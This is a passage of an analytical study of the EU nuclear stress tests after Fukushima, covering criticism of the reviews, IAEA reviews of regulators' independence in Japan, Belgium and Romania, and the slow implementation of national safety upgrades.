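Markus Kühni tested the review by sending the reviewers evidence about a single reactor, Mühleberg. Kühni spoke for Greenpeace Switzerland at the public meeting in Brussels on 8 May 2012 and also set out the case in writing. According to *EU stress test* (Kühni, 2012), Mühleberg's original safety systems were not reliable in an earthquake, and the plant received its full licence in 1992 only after adding a protected emergency system.

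Kühni alleged that the operator's stress test report nonetheless counted the old systems as earthquake-proof. The report left out two buildings the systems depended on, both of which had failed earlier earthquake checks. The operator also raised the stated strength of the main control room building from 0.09 g to 0.28 g without any structural work. A new calculation can legitimately find more strength than an old, conservative one, but Kühni said that the Swiss regulator, ENSI, had admitted not reviewing the new figures.

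ENSI had also told operators to use the original design earthquakes so that their results could be compared with those of other European countries. Kühni objected that provisional results from a newer hazard study had been available since May 2011, and that earlier work had already suggested the original values were too low by a factor of at least two. If those values were too low, the margins Switzerland reported were too large.

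Kühni had submitted these points through the website for public comments. The reviewers nevertheless concluded that the Swiss analyses of earthquakes and floods were "up to date, thorough and in accordance with ENSREG specifications". The head of the review team, Bojan Tomic, said the Swiss plants had high safety margins and were very robust (ENSI, 2012).

The official findings on cooling water were closer to Kühni's. Kühni complained that the operator had counted several intakes on one river as separate heat sinks. The reviewers also found that Mühleberg's two intakes were not fully alternative sources, and Swissinfo reported that providing an alternative source was the only one of five recommended good practices that Switzerland had yet to adopt. ENSI had ordered the operator to prove that the Wohlensee dam, a kilometre upstream, would withstand a 10,000-year earthquake. After finding that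 the operator had not submitted an updated assessment, ENSI set a new deadline of 31 January 2012.

The published documents do not show who was right about the buildings. The reviewers may have examined Kühni's evidence and rejected it, or never considered it. The Board passed such comments to national regulators, so a complaint that ENSI had checked too little could be sent to ENSI itself. A peer review that invites the public to question regulators needs someone other than those regulators to answer the complaints.

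Governments had more success in getting answers. Austria's Umweltbundesamt also published an expert statement on Mühleberg in 2012. Its recommendations included studying whether landslides into the Wohlensee could send a flood wave towards the plant when the river was already high. ENSI replied to each recommendation and accepted that the plant's ability to withstand a 10,000-year earthquake had to be proved again.

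### What the tests left out

Wenisch and Becker's broadest objection was that the public expected a full safety assessment and got a limited study of natural hazards and their consequences. They drew heavily on Renneberg's 2011 study for the Greens in the European Parliament. Greenpeace was still making the same objection a decade after Fukushima, in *Lessons Not Learned From Fukushima* (2021).

**Ageing.** The reactors in the 2012 study were 28 years old on average. Over time, neutrons make the steel of a reactor vessel more brittle, pipes corrode and crack, and cable insulation deteriorates. A margin calculated for sound equipment will be too large if the equipment is worn or broken. In January 2012, while reviewers were reading the Belgian report, a monthly check at Tihange 1 found that an emergency diesel generator had been out of order for a week. Regulators could reply that they already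 dealt with ageing through inspections and ten-yearly safety reviews, and that nobody could examine thousands of components in five months. This is a fair reason for a narrow exercise, but it does not fully answer the objection that the calculated margins may be too large.

The tests did not examine safety culture, meaning how carefully staff ran their plants. The Swedish regulator had placed Ringhals under special supervision in July 2009 because of repeated failures in safety culture. In May 2011, a vacuum cleaner left in the containment of Ringhals 2 caught fire during a pressure test. Workers cleaning up afterwards found welding scrap in the sprinkler system that cools the containment in an accident, and inspectors later found more at Ringhals 4. The scrap may have been there since the 1980s or 1990s. According to the regulator, the operator had tested the sprinklers with air instead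 of water.

Ringhals 2 has only one issue mark in the European Commission's table, so a plant could do well in it while its regulator had serious doubts about how the plant was run. The case is more direct evidence about a regulator than most of what the stress tests collected. Sweden's regulator had noticed a pattern of failures, used its powers and refused to lift the supervision in November 2011, when problems remained. But it had also allowed a testing method that could miss the scrap for perhaps twenty years.

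Official documents were inconsistent about whether the tests covered aircraft crashes. The European Commission had said the tests would cover both natural and man-made hazards, but ENSREG grouped aircraft crashes with terrorist attacks and said that these "involve different competent authorities". In practice, the tests covered the loss of power that a crash might cause, but not the impact on the building.

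Renneberg objected, persuasively, that an aircraft can also hit a reactor by accident, and that the damage is the same whatever the pilot intended. Preventing hijackings may be a job for the police, but a nuclear regulator is well placed to judge whether a wall would withstand a crash. The foreign reviewers counted resistance to aircraft crashes as a strength of German plants because it also helps against earthquakes. A country could therefore get credit for strong buildings even though not every country had to report how its own would perform in a crash.

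Belgium assessed aircraft crashes in a separate national report. According to Wenisch and Becker, an aircraft could send debris through the containment at Doel or Tihange and very probably disable the cooling, so the core would melt with the containment open. Governments have good reason to keep the details of such findings from potential attackers. This justifies a confidential review of each plant, but the separate security track discussed only general methods.

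Doel is 15 kilometres from Antwerp, and Wenisch and Becker thought it nearly impossible to evacuate everyone there in time. The Krško plant is in Slovenia, but more of the people within 25 kilometres of it live in Croatia, so an evacuation would need both governments to act together. The Board acknowledged that emergency planning was important, although it was outside the reviewers' mandate. The regulators could reasonably defend leaving it out, because other authorities usually plan evacuations. At the May meeting, the Board said that it had commissioned a study to identify the bodies responsible for emergency planning in each EU country.

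Germany showed that it was possible to define how robust a plant should be, as Renneberg had wanted. In the German national test, the Reactor Safety Commission, an expert advisory body, set a basic level that every operating plant had to meet and three higher levels with progressively larger margins. To reach the first higher level for flooding, a plant had to withstand water one metre above its design flood. The severe flood that the Belgian operator examined at Doel was only 85 centimetres above the design level. A common scale would have been somewhat crude, since an extra metre of water is much less likely at some sites than at others, but it would have given reviewers a basis for judging a margin too small.

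### Whether regulators could judge one another

Greenpeace argued in its briefing that some regulators were not independent of bodies that promote or operate nuclear power, although EU law required them to be. It named none, so the claim is hard to assess. Renneberg's argument does not depend on any regulator breaking the law. Renneberg argued that regulators had spent years telling the public that their plants were safe, so in the stress tests they were reviewing their own statements, and that their foreign colleagues would find it difficult to criticise them in public. Renneberg predicted that the peer review would identify "only evident deficiencies".

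The country reviews partly test this prediction. At Tihange, the reviewers learned during their visit that a tank holding 500 cubic metres of fuel was not qualified to withstand an earthquake, and they asked for an analysis of the fire or flood it might cause. In Spain, they doubted that Almaraz would have as much time in a severe accident as claimed, and they recommended more technical staff for the regulator. Sweden's regulator agreed during the country visit to reconsider how it assessed earthquakes. Some of these points took expertise and persistence to uncover, so Renneberg was too pessimistic, although the reviewers may have missed the problem Kühni complained about.

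Dehousse, a law professor and a judge at the EU's General Court, and Verhoeven found signs of restraint in the wording of the Board's overall report. They argue that in a peer review each regulator knows it depends on the others' opinion. They quote the finding that "in most cases the design is robust, with strong safety features" as an example of "bureaucratic carefulness". The phrase "in most cases" implies that some designs were not robust, but the sentence does not identify them. The Board also described the assessment of margins as "quite diverse" and the work on extreme weather as "even less satisfactory", although it had not called the earlier work unsatisfactory.

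Dehousse and Verhoeven note that the European Commission reported individual findings in less reassuring terms than the regulators did, such as the four reactors with less than an hour to restore safety functions. The Commission's experts had taken part in the same review, so the contrast suggests that the regulators' wording was a choice. But the Commission had its own reason to stress the gaps, because it was considering stronger EU legislation on nuclear safety.

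Some of the Board's caution was also justified on technical grounds. The Board pointed out that a safety feature that works well at one plant may be much less useful at another, and Dehousse and Verhoeven agree. Reviewers who had spent three or four days in a country would have been unwise to make sweeping statements about it.

The country reports were often blunter than the Board's summary. Reviewers wrote of "relatively weak safety margins" at Tihange and found that Sweden's method of assessing earthquakes did not fully meet international standards. The review teams controlled the text of the country reports, but ENSREG had to endorse the summary. The regulators' dependence on one another therefore seems to have softened the summary more than the individual findings, which makes the country reports the better main source for comparing regulators.

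The presence of Austrian reviewers also makes it less likely that regulators simply protected one another. Austria had no reactors to defend, and its reviewers were among the most active questioners. Austria could make it awkward for the others to ignore a subject, but it could not determine the final text, on which it abstained.

### From crisis to routine administration

In *Stress-Testing Europe* (2019), Başak Saraç-Lesavre and Brice Laurent, who study the politics of science and technology, focus less on whether the tests found every weakness than on how the exercise changed European nuclear politics. They argue that it turned a crisis into ordinary administration and gave European institutions a wider view of what national regulators did.

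The record of the tests supports both parts of this argument. In March 2011, politicians were talking about closing reactors that failed the tests. A year later, regulators were discussing recommendations, action plans and further visits. This shift made the dispute easier to manage and moved attention away from whether particular plants should run at all, the question Greenpeace most wanted to raise.

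Regulators had to explain their methods to foreign colleagues and publish the results. This also helped Greenpeace. Wenisch and Becker could compare plants in ten countries because the regulators had answered the same questions within a few months and published their answers in English.

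## What reviews of the regulators themselves found

The stress tests examined what regulators wrote about their plants, but not who appointed the regulators' heads, who set their budgets, or whether they had enough qualified staff. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013), which accompanied a proposal to revise EU nuclear safety law, listed the regulator's independence from the licence holder among the important subjects that the tests had not explicitly treated.

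### Rigor and independence

Regulators that are independent of government and industry are often more rigorous, meaning they demand, check and enforce more, since a regulator that fears its minister will probably ask for less. But a safety office inside a ministry may be very exacting as long as the minister leaves it alone, and a regulator that is fully independent by law may have too few specialists to question an operator's calculations.

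A national stress test report shows which analyses a regulator demanded and which answers it accepted, so it is evidence of the regulator's rigor but poor evidence of its independence. This is partly because Europe's leaders had publicly called for thorough checks in 2011, so a regulator that simply followed its government's wishes would also have been thorough. Independence matters most when a strict decision is unwelcome. A reviewer has to judge it by looking at the regulator's legal framework, funding and staff, and at past decisions that went against someone's interests.

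### How an IRRS mission works

The IAEA has organised such reviews since 2006 through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS). A team of senior regulators from other countries compares a country's laws and its regulator with the IAEA's safety standards. The country has to request the mission and agrees its scope in advance. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to Belgium* (2013) describes the steps in detail for that year's mission to Belgium.

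| Step | What happens | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The government asks the IAEA for a mission | March 2011 |
| Preparatory meeting | The regulator and the team's leaders agree which activities to review | 15–16 May 2013 |
| Self-assessment | The regulator answers a questionnaire based on IAEA standards and drafts its own action plan | Sent to the team by the end of September 2013 |
| Mission | The team interviews staff and ministry officials and watches inspectors at work | 1–13 December 2013 |
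| Follow-up | A team returns to check what the country has done | 2017 |

Eighteen regulators from 14 countries took part in the Belgian mission, with support from IAEA staff. They watched Belgian inspectors at the Tihange nuclear plant, a hospital and several other sites, and observed an emergency exercise. For each weakness, they recorded their observations, quoted the relevant IAEA requirement, and made a recommendation or a milder suggestion. The first nine recommendations were for the government. Addressing the government was an advantage over the stress tests, where the reviewers mostly addressed regulators, because a regulator can't change the law that governs it or raise its own budget.

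The two kinds of review are otherwise alike. Both start from the regulator's account of itself and rely on colleagues from other countries, and neither can force anyone to act. The IAEA calls its missions "neither an inspection nor an audit", the same phrase the EU used for peer reviews in its 2009 directive. The IAEA also warns against comparing the number of recommendations between countries. Differences in scope alone would distort the comparison. The mission to Belgium covered hospitals, transport and waste as well as reactors, while Japan had asked for a review of nuclear power plants only.

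### The mission to Japan in 2007

Japan hosted a team of ten regulators from nine countries from 25 to 30 June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident. André-Claude Lacoste led the team and Philippe Jamet gave the closing remarks for the IAEA. Both were later leading figures in the stress tests.

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and was attached to the ministry's energy agency. Both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) described this arrangement but concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as IAEA standards required. It suggested only that Japanese law could reflect this independence more clearly in future.

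The team gave little support for this conclusion. It cited the minister's legal duty to put safety before promotion if the two conflicted, and a ministry plan based on that priority. It did not say whether NISA was independent of the ministry as a whole, although the minister signed the reactor licences. The team also noted that some NISA staff were METI recruits who would move between the ministry's departments throughout their careers, usually every two or three years. Officials who expect to return to a ministry that promotes nuclear power have an obvious reason to avoid trouble with it, but the team discussed this rotation only as a threat to NISA's expertise.

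The team noticed some weaknesses that mattered in 2011. Japan had no legal rules on accidents beyond the design basis, because it considered preventive measures sufficient, and operators prepared for severe accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA continue to develop its approach to such accidents. It also found that events at foreign plants had usually not led to countermeasures in Japan. Inspectors could inspect only at times fixed by law, and in some cases relied on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator for anything more. The team recommended giving them the authority to inspect at any time.

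None of these points was among the team's five high priorities for Japan. One of the five was that NISA should foster frank and open relations with the industry, based on mutual understanding and respect. The team had the impression that NISA tended to overrule operators when it should have listened to them.

### What Japan's parliament found in 2012

After the accident, Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up an independent commission of inquiry. Its ten members held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, and had the legal power to demand documents. The commission concluded in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) that the regulators' lack of expertise had resulted in *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the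 public's. It called the regulators' independence from politicians, the ministries promoting nuclear energy and the operators "a mockery".

In its most damaging example, the commission reported that NISA had told the operators they did not need to consider a station blackout, because one was unlikely and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the operators to write a report explaining why they did not need to. The commission got the evidence only by using its legal powers, after NISA had failed to respond to several requests.

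The commission also found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but gave it no specific instructions. The commission attributed this inaction to the years that regulators and operators had spent assuring the public that nuclear power was safe. A new safety rule would have implied that existing reactors were not safe enough, and might have led to lawsuits or shutdowns. TEPCO and the other power companies resisted new rules through their lobbying association, and the regulators gave in.

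The commission had the benefit of hindsight, and its chairman's claim that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture is hard to test. The documents on the blackout rules are much stronger evidence. They are also consistent with the 2007 team's impression of an overbearing regulator. NISA made many detailed decisions for operators, and it could well have been strict about those while yielding to operators on the few questions that might have stopped a reactor from operating.

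A better peer review in 2007 probably could not have uncovered the correspondence, because a team that visits for six days at the government's invitation cannot obtain documents that the regulator would rather not show. But NISA's place inside METI and the lack of rules on severe accidents were no secret, and the team recorded both. It drew only mild conclusions from them, which is a more serious problem for peer review because a longer visit would not have solved it.

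The 2007 IAEA team had found NISA's independence adequate, but after the accident some people remembered its advice as stronger than it was. In May 2011 another IAEA team told Japan to ensure the independence of its regulator, and The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) claimed that Japan had received the same advice in 2007.

Even the 2007 team's clear recommendation on inspections had little effect. A Japanese regulator who assisted the next mission, in January 2016, said that Japan had never acted on the problem, according to Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). By then Japan had replaced NISA with a new regulator, set up in 2012. The IAEA (2016) found that this regulator had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence. In January 2020, more than twelve years after the first team had asked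 for stronger inspections, a follow-up team reported that Japan had strengthened them, according to the IAEA.

### Belgium

The Belgian regulator, FANC, also reported to a minister with an interest in energy, the Minister of Home Affairs, who was responsible for the State Secretary for Energy. The 2013 team saw no sign that energy policy had unduly influenced FANC's decisions, but it recommended that the government clearly separate responsibility for FANC from responsibility for energy.

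This resembles the verdict on Japan, where the arrangement also seemed to work in practice but the law needed improvement. However, the team in Belgium made a full recommendation and could cite an actual decision. Two reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, had been idle for several months after flaws were found in their steel pressure vessels. The government asked FANC for information and for a possible restart date, but left the decision to FANC. Idle reactors are expensive, so this was a fair test of FANC's independence, and a much better one than a minister's legal duty to put safety first.

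FANC had other protections. A royal decree appointed its general manager for six years, and the government could dismiss him only in exceptional circumstances. The minister could annul FANC's decisions but had done so only twice, both times on procedural grounds. Its money came from levies and fees paid by the companies and institutions it regulated. This kept FANC out of the annual negotiations over the state budget, but it also tied FANC's income to the size of the industry, and Belgium had passed a law in 2003 to phase out nuclear power.

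The team found more serious limits on FANC's powers. Only the government could issue binding rules for nuclear plants, except on narrow technical matters. About 40 new or amended rules were in preparation, and a quarter of them were already with the minister, who could change a draft without FANC's knowledge. FANC's inspectors also had no legal right to inspect an operator's contractors.

Belgium's stress test results also showed that FANC was willing to look for problems. It published an unusually detailed account of how a flood would disable Tihange, and it extended the Belgian tests to aircraft crashes, toxic and explosive gases, shock waves and computer hacking. The international peer review did not cover FANC's *National report for nuclear power plants* on these man-made events, so FANC had nothing to gain from the foreign reviewers by doing the extra work. The IAEA team judged that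 Belgium had thoroughly assessed the implications of Fukushima and had scheduled the resulting improvements.

The mission also helps to explain Tihange's weak flood protection. FANC could propose rules, but only the government could make them binding, and the royal decree on safety requirements for nuclear installations dates only from 30 November 2011, a month after the operators' final stress test reports. The government was therefore partly responsible for missing requirements, but so was FANC, since the government could not delay a rule that FANC had never proposed.

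Belgium acted on at least some of the advice, and over thirteen years the main concern moved from the regulator's place in government to its resources. When a team returned in 2017, the IAEA reported that the country had clarified the regulator's role and strengthened its independence. After a second full mission in June 2023, the IAEA stressed the need to secure enough money and expertise for the regulator as Belgium's nuclear plans changed. The most recent follow-up, from 23 to 27 March 2026, reviewed progress on the 2023 findings. The team's announcement, reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium's Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2026), was again favourable about the country's commitment.

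### Romania

An IAEA team reviewed Romania's regulator, CNCAN, from 17 to 28 January 2011, ending six weeks before the Fukushima accident. The team praised Romania's openness and legal framework. It also suggested that the government give CNCAN enough money and staff and more freedom to manage its own organisation, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA finishes regulatory review of Romania*.

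The staffing problem persisted. At the 2017 follow-up, team leader Miguel Santini said work remained to be done "due to staffing constraints", the IAEA reported, although the government had recently taken steps to change the law. In 2023 another team told CNCAN to develop a comprehensive human resources plan (Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews regulatory framework in Romania*).

In Romania's stress test, the Cernavodă plant had a calculated earthquake margin, but the reviewers found little on cliff edges or further upgrades. A plausible explanation is that a capable operator did a good study and the understaffed regulator, CNCAN, did not press for the next one. However, the reviewers did not attribute these gaps to CNCAN's staffing, and Belgium and France also had large gaps.

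After the stress tests, the two kinds of review gave quite different impressions. In 2013 European reviewers called Romania's schedule for its improvements "ambitious and commendable", which Romania quoted at an ENSREG workshop in April 2015. They were judging a list of promised measures, most of which the operator would have to carry out, while the IAEA teams were asking whether the regulator had enough staff to check them. A country with a good schedule could still have an understaffed regulator, and someone who read only the European documents would not have learned about the staffing problem.

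### The EU's rules on independence

Article 5 of the EU's 2009 Nuclear Safety Directive required each regulator to be functionally separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, and to have the legal powers, staff and money it needed. In its October 2012 communication on the stress tests, the European Commission called the provisions on independence "minimal". It warned that they might not stop a country from splitting the regulator's work between several bodies or placing it directly inside a ministry, such as the economy ministry.

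Japan's experience supports this warning. The IAEA standard of 2007 also required a regulator to be effectively independent of bodies that promote nuclear technology, and an experienced team decided that NISA met this requirement. A European government with a similar arrangement could have argued that its regulator was effectively independent under the directive.

In its 2013 impact assessment, the Commission reported on a preliminary check of the draft measures that 21 member states had sent it for putting the directive into national law. The drafts largely met the directive's main requirements, but their legal solutions varied widely. The directive contained no criteria for deciding whether a regulator was effectively independent, and in some member states several bodies still shared the regulator's responsibilities or a ministry held them directly. The directive also fell short of the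 IAEA's requirements, as updated in 2010.

This is good evidence that the rules were weak, but it does not show that any European regulator was captured. In this part of its assessment, the Commission did not name the countries concerned or cite a case of a ministry overruling its regulator on safety. It was also arguing for its own proposal. But support for stronger regulators also came from within the nuclear industry, which was divided over new legislation in the Commission's public consultation. Those in favour mainly wanted to strengthen the role, competence and independence of national regulators. The EU adopted stricter rules on independence in 2014.

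## What was built and changed after the review

The peer reviewers could not order changes, so their recommendations took effect only where a national regulator or an operator took them up. By April 2013 all 17 countries had done this on paper by publishing lists of improvements, mostly with dates, and operators had bought a lot of mobile equipment. But the work often took years longer than planned, and much of it had begun before the foreign reviewers reported.

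### From recommendations to national plans

EU leaders backed the idea of a follow-up plan at their June 2012 summit, according to ASN (2012). In its plan, dated 25 July, ENSREG asked each regulator to publish a *national action plan* by the end of the year, listing its country's post-Fukushima improvements and their deadlines. Each national plan had to cover the regulator's own conclusions and the foreign reviewers' recommendations. In October the European Commission urged countries to complete the vast majority of the improvements by 2015.

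The countries then reviewed one another's plans at a workshop in Brussels from 22 to 26 April 2013. Sixty-four experts took part, and rapporteurs working in pairs wrote up the findings for countries other than their own. ENSREG said the workshop reviewed the content and progress of the plans and did not technically assess individual measures. Reviewers could therefore identify a missing deadline, but not determine whether a new pump would be powerful enough.

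Most of the findings were polite, with the same phrases of praise recurring from country to country, but a few were more critical. Sweden's plan consisted mainly of investigations to decide what to build. Germany had no schedule for some further work proposed by its Reactor Safety Commission. Spain had left filtered venting and hydrogen recombiners to the last phase of its plan, although the reviewers considered both crucial.

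The workshop also showed that the Commission's target was unrealistic. Countries expected to make most of their major modifications between 2015 and 2018, and the latest deadline was 2020. ENSREG gave some good reasons for these late dates. Operators could order a mobile generator at once, but a new cooling system needed analysis, design and often the regulator's approval. Only a few manufacturers could supply some of the equipment.

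Countries differed in how they made the improvements compulsory. Ukraine made compliance with the schedule a condition of its operators' licences, and the Czech plan was enforceable. According to its *National Action Plan*, Spain's regulator, CSN, set out the required measures in formal instructions to operators, and its board monitored compliance.

Belgium's operator carried out its stress test plan without binding orders from FANC, the national regulator. In April 2013 ENSREG found the work mainly on schedule. Only three actions were due to run until 2017, and a handful had no date. Progress later slowed. FANC's *National progress report on the stress tests of nuclear power plants* (2014) noted that some actions had been amended or cancelled. An international review published by FANC (2017) still listed the plan among the operator's remaining work, and FANC published another progress report,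 *Belgian Stress Tests*, in 2019.

The Czech Republic had an enforceable plan but did not issue its final report until October 2023, so the lack of binding orders does not by itself explain the delays. Enforceability may still have affected whether operators completed expensive measures at all, but that is harder to tell from the dates.

### How much the countries finished

ENSREG held a second workshop in April 2015, and this time the reviewers concentrated on changes to the plans, especially delays and the reasons for them. According to *EU Stress Tests* (2015), by the Swiss regulator ENSI, the reviewers accepted its technical explanation for delays to new cooling systems for the spent fuel pools at Beznau and Mühleberg. ENSI was describing a review of its own plan, but its account does show that regulators had to justify missed deadlines to foreign colleagues.

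The table compares the completion dates that nine countries gave in April 2013 with the latest document in ENSREG's list for each.

| Country | Planned completion | Latest document listed |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Almost everything by the end of 2013 | Final report, May 2018 |
| United Kingdom | End of 2014 | Updated plan, December 2017 |
| Germany | Mostly by 2015, some work undated | Reviewers' report, June 2015 |
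| Spain | End of 2016 | Updated plan, December 2017 |
| Bulgaria | End of 2017 | Final report, October 2023 |
| Czech Republic | End of 2017 | Final report, October 2023 |
| Finland | 2018 | Final report, March 2021 |
| France | 2018, with some tasks later | Final report, December 2020 |
| Ukraine | No overall date | Final report, December 2023 |

Among the other countries, Romania planned to finish in 2015, the Netherlands in 2016, Switzerland in 2017, Hungary and Slovenia in 2018, and Sweden in 2020. Slovakia expected to act on the results of its analyses after 2015.

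The Bulgarian and Czech final reports came almost six years after the planned completion dates. A single unfinished study could keep a plan open, so the plants did not necessarily go without new equipment for that long. Germany, Spain and the UK have no final reports, but they may have completed everything and stopped reporting to ENSREG.

Greenpeace (2021) pointed out that some countries had published several updates since 2015 and others none. The criticism is fair because the process relied on openness instead of legal force, and outsiders cannot put much pressure on a country if they can't tell whether it has finished the work or just stopped reporting.

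ENSREG issued summaries of the participating countries' progress in 2019, 2021 and 2024. In 2026 the European Commission said that no more summaries were planned, but that ENSREG would continue to follow countries with open actions. Some of the work was therefore probably still unfinished about fifteen years after the accident.

### Venting and core cooling

By April 2013, countries that lacked filtered venting had responded differently to the Board's recommendation on protecting containments. ENSREG praised Romania for promptly introducing filtered venting designed to survive an earthquake. Spain planned to have it by the end of 2016. Belgium had not yet settled the detailed design, which put its target date at risk, and the UK was still considering whether to install it.

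Ukraine had approved filtered venting for its larger VVER-1000 reactors just after Fukushima and was still studying whether its two smaller VVER-440s needed it. This account distinguishes between the two reactor types, which makes it clearer than the Commission's conflicting statements of October 2012.

Hungary planned instead to cool the containment from outside, which would remove heat and so limit the pressure without releasing gas. ENSREG accepted different ways of protecting containments, but noted that Hungary's regulator still had to verify that the method would work and would not impair existing safety systems. Counting the filters installed after 2012 would therefore understate what countries did about the recommendation.

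France already had filters, but it was studying how to make them trap more radioactive iodine. The reviewers wanted this to have greater priority.

Finland and Sweden had the four reactors whose fuel could start to heat up within 40 minutes of a total blackout. At Olkiluoto, Finland planned a separate way of pumping water into the reactors, using the firefighting system and additional booster pumps. It was also considering steam-driven pumps for the first phase of an accident. Finland preferred permanently installed systems to relying more heavily on mobile equipment, which made sense at Olkiluoto because workers would have so little time.

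Sweden planned independent core cooling systems, and the reviewers asked it to treat them as a high priority. The 2020 deadline in its plan was the latest in Europe. The reviewers' concern was reasonable, since the weakness was urgent and Sweden was still investigating exactly what to build. Sweden had set specific periods for which a plant must remain safe after losing power, which ENSREG considered good practice.

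### France's hardened core

The most ambitious programme was France's *hardened core*, a small set of equipment and staff arrangements built to survive events far beyond the plant's design basis. It is meant to prevent the fuel from melting or limit the damage if it does, avoid a large release of radioactivity, and let the operator keep managing the emergency.

EDF had to add another electricity generator and another emergency water supply at each reactor, and a new crisis centre at each site. The hardened safety core would also include mobile equipment, communications and instruments. If a flood or earthquake exceeded the design basis and disabled the ordinary safety systems, this second, stronger set might still work, so the French approach did not depend on deciding exactly how severe such an event could be.

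EDF also created a rapid response force, with specialised crews and mobile equipment kept away from the plants. The force was operational by April 2013, and by 2014 it was meant to be able to intervene on all the reactors at a four-reactor site at once, within 24 hours. Fukushima had shown that an earthquake or flood can damage several reactors and exhaust the staff on site. Plants would still need their own equipment, because fuel can begin to melt well before 24 hours have passed.

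In 2013 the timetable, which ran to 2018, seemed ambitious to ENSREG for such extensive modifications. The work fell behind, and in 2019, after construction difficulties, ASN gave EDF until the end of 2020 to bring the additional diesel generators into service. France's final report to ENSREG is also dated December 2020, but that is not proof that the whole hardened core was complete. France had always intended to leave some tasks to later periodic safety reviews.

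A late finish is poor evidence of a weak regulator, because a country that required little of its operators could easily have met its schedule. ASN required new buildings and generators for the largest fleet in Europe, while the UK could aim to finish by 2014 because most of its planned actions were studies, assessments or reviews.

### What the improvements were expected to cost

In October 2012 the Commission estimated that the improvements would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, or €10 billion to €25 billion for the EU's 132 operating reactors. It based these figures on estimates published by the French regulator.

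The Commission's lower estimates of €30 million per reactor and €10 billion in total do not match. At €30 million each, 132 reactors would cost about €4 billion, while a total of €10 billion implies an average of about €76 million. The upper estimates are closer, since €200 million per reactor would come to about €26 billion. The Commission did not explain the difference, but it may have assumed that few reactors would need as little as €30 million.

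France had 44% of the reactors, so its costs were a sensible starting point, but it was not clear that they applied to other countries, because some already had bunkered safety systems and others had reactors that would soon close. At Wylfa in Wales, the UK chose measures that could improve safety quickly, because the reactor would have closed before longer projects were finished.

The Commission's cost estimate of €10 billion to €25 billion is best read as a rough forecast, not as what Europe actually spent. The Commission said that the national action plans would have to confirm its figures, but ENSREG's 2013 summary of those plans gives no costs. A reliable total would be difficult to calculate afterwards because countries combined post-Fukushima work with periodic safety reviews, older modernisation programmes and projects to run reactors for longer. If an operator also needed a new generator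 to extend a plant's life, for example, it would be unclear how much of the generator's cost to attribute to the stress tests.

### Common rules on natural hazards

In 2014, WENRA responded to the Board's request for common guidance by revising its reference levels and adding a set on natural hazards. The new set made an event with a 10,000-year return period the common target for the design basis and kept 0.1 g as the minimum design earthquake. Where engineers could not calculate a 10,000-year event with acceptable certainty, they had to choose another event and justify that it gave equivalent safety.

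The last provision closely fits the dispute with France over the 10,000-year flood. A country could keep using its own method, but it now had to show that the result was equally safe. Other regulators might still disagree about whether it had done so.

WENRA presented the revised levels at the ENSREG workshop in April 2015. Each country still had to put them into its rules, and its operators had to comply. ENSREG had already called this a challenge for Spain in 2013. Belgium had made an earlier version compulsory by royal decree in 2011, according to The Brussels Times' *Nuclear safety in Belgium on par with neighbouring countries*, but in 2017 its operator still had to implement the 2014 levels.

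The same article describes FANC's comparison of the rules in Belgium with those in other countries that use similar technology. FANC concluded that the rules provided a similar level of safety everywhere, though countries were stricter in different areas and applied the rules differently according to local conditions. Common standards can reduce differences in what regulators formally require, but they show much less about how carefully each regulator carries out its checks.

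### Whether the reviewers caused the changes

Many of the measures in the national action plans would have existed without the stress tests. German operators had installed filtered venting and hydrogen protection after Chernobyl, and Sweden had begun its severe accident measures in the 1980s. Slovakia had started several improvements long before Fukushima, following its periodic safety reviews, and ENSREG wrote that the stress tests there "only confirmed that the right decisions had been taken".

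Other measures were responses to Fukushima but came too early for the peer reviewers to have prompted them. Switzerland opened a national store of emergency equipment at Reitnau in June 2011, about seven months before the reviewers met in Luxembourg. Operators in many countries bought mobile pumps and generators soon after the accident. ASN had already called for the hardened core in its own conclusions, published in January 2012.

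In the UK, ONR's *Fukushima lessons learned* (2012) said the national action plan drew heavily on reports the regulator had already written. Preparing the plan for ENSREG probably changed how the UK presented its work more than the work itself.

In 2015, European reviewers singled out the reinforcement of the Wohlensee dam, upstream of the Mühleberg plant, as a good example of reducing a hazard at its source. But ENSI had questioned the dam's earthquake resistance before the peer review produced its findings, so the reviewers' later praise does not show that they were responsible for the reinforcement.

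The stress tests' effect on existing programmes is harder to judge. The Czech Republic shortened some deadlines after Fukushima, and Ukraine changed the scope and priorities of upgrades it had already planned. The accident, public pressure and the stress tests could each have contributed. Every EU country with working reactors took part in the tests, so they cannot be compared with a similar EU country that went through the same political shock without a peer review.

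A few changes can be connected to the reviewers much more directly:

| What the reviewers recommended or questioned | What followed |
|---|---|
| Europe lacked common guidance on natural hazards and margins | WENRA revised its reference levels in 2014 |
| France made little use of probabilistic methods for earthquakes | ASN asked EDF to add them at safety reviews, beginning with a study at Saint-Alban |
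| Sweden's earthquake assessments did not fully meet international standards | Its regulator agreed during the country visit to reconsider its approach |

All three concern methods or standards rather than equipment, which is roughly what one would expect. After Fukushima, a regulator did not need foreign experts to see that more generators would be useful, but it could easily have kept using a familiar method of calculating earthquake hazard if nobody from abroad had questioned it. Better methods can eventually lead to stronger plants, but only if the new calculations reveal a weakness and the regulator requires the operator to correct it.

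The reviewers may also have made it harder to abandon improvements quietly. Regulators had published their deadlines and knew in 2013 that a second review was likely, which would have given even a reluctant regulator some reason to keep pressing its operators. Any such effect is nearly impossible to measure, and it would have weakened once a country stopped publishing updates.

### The war at Zaporizhzhia

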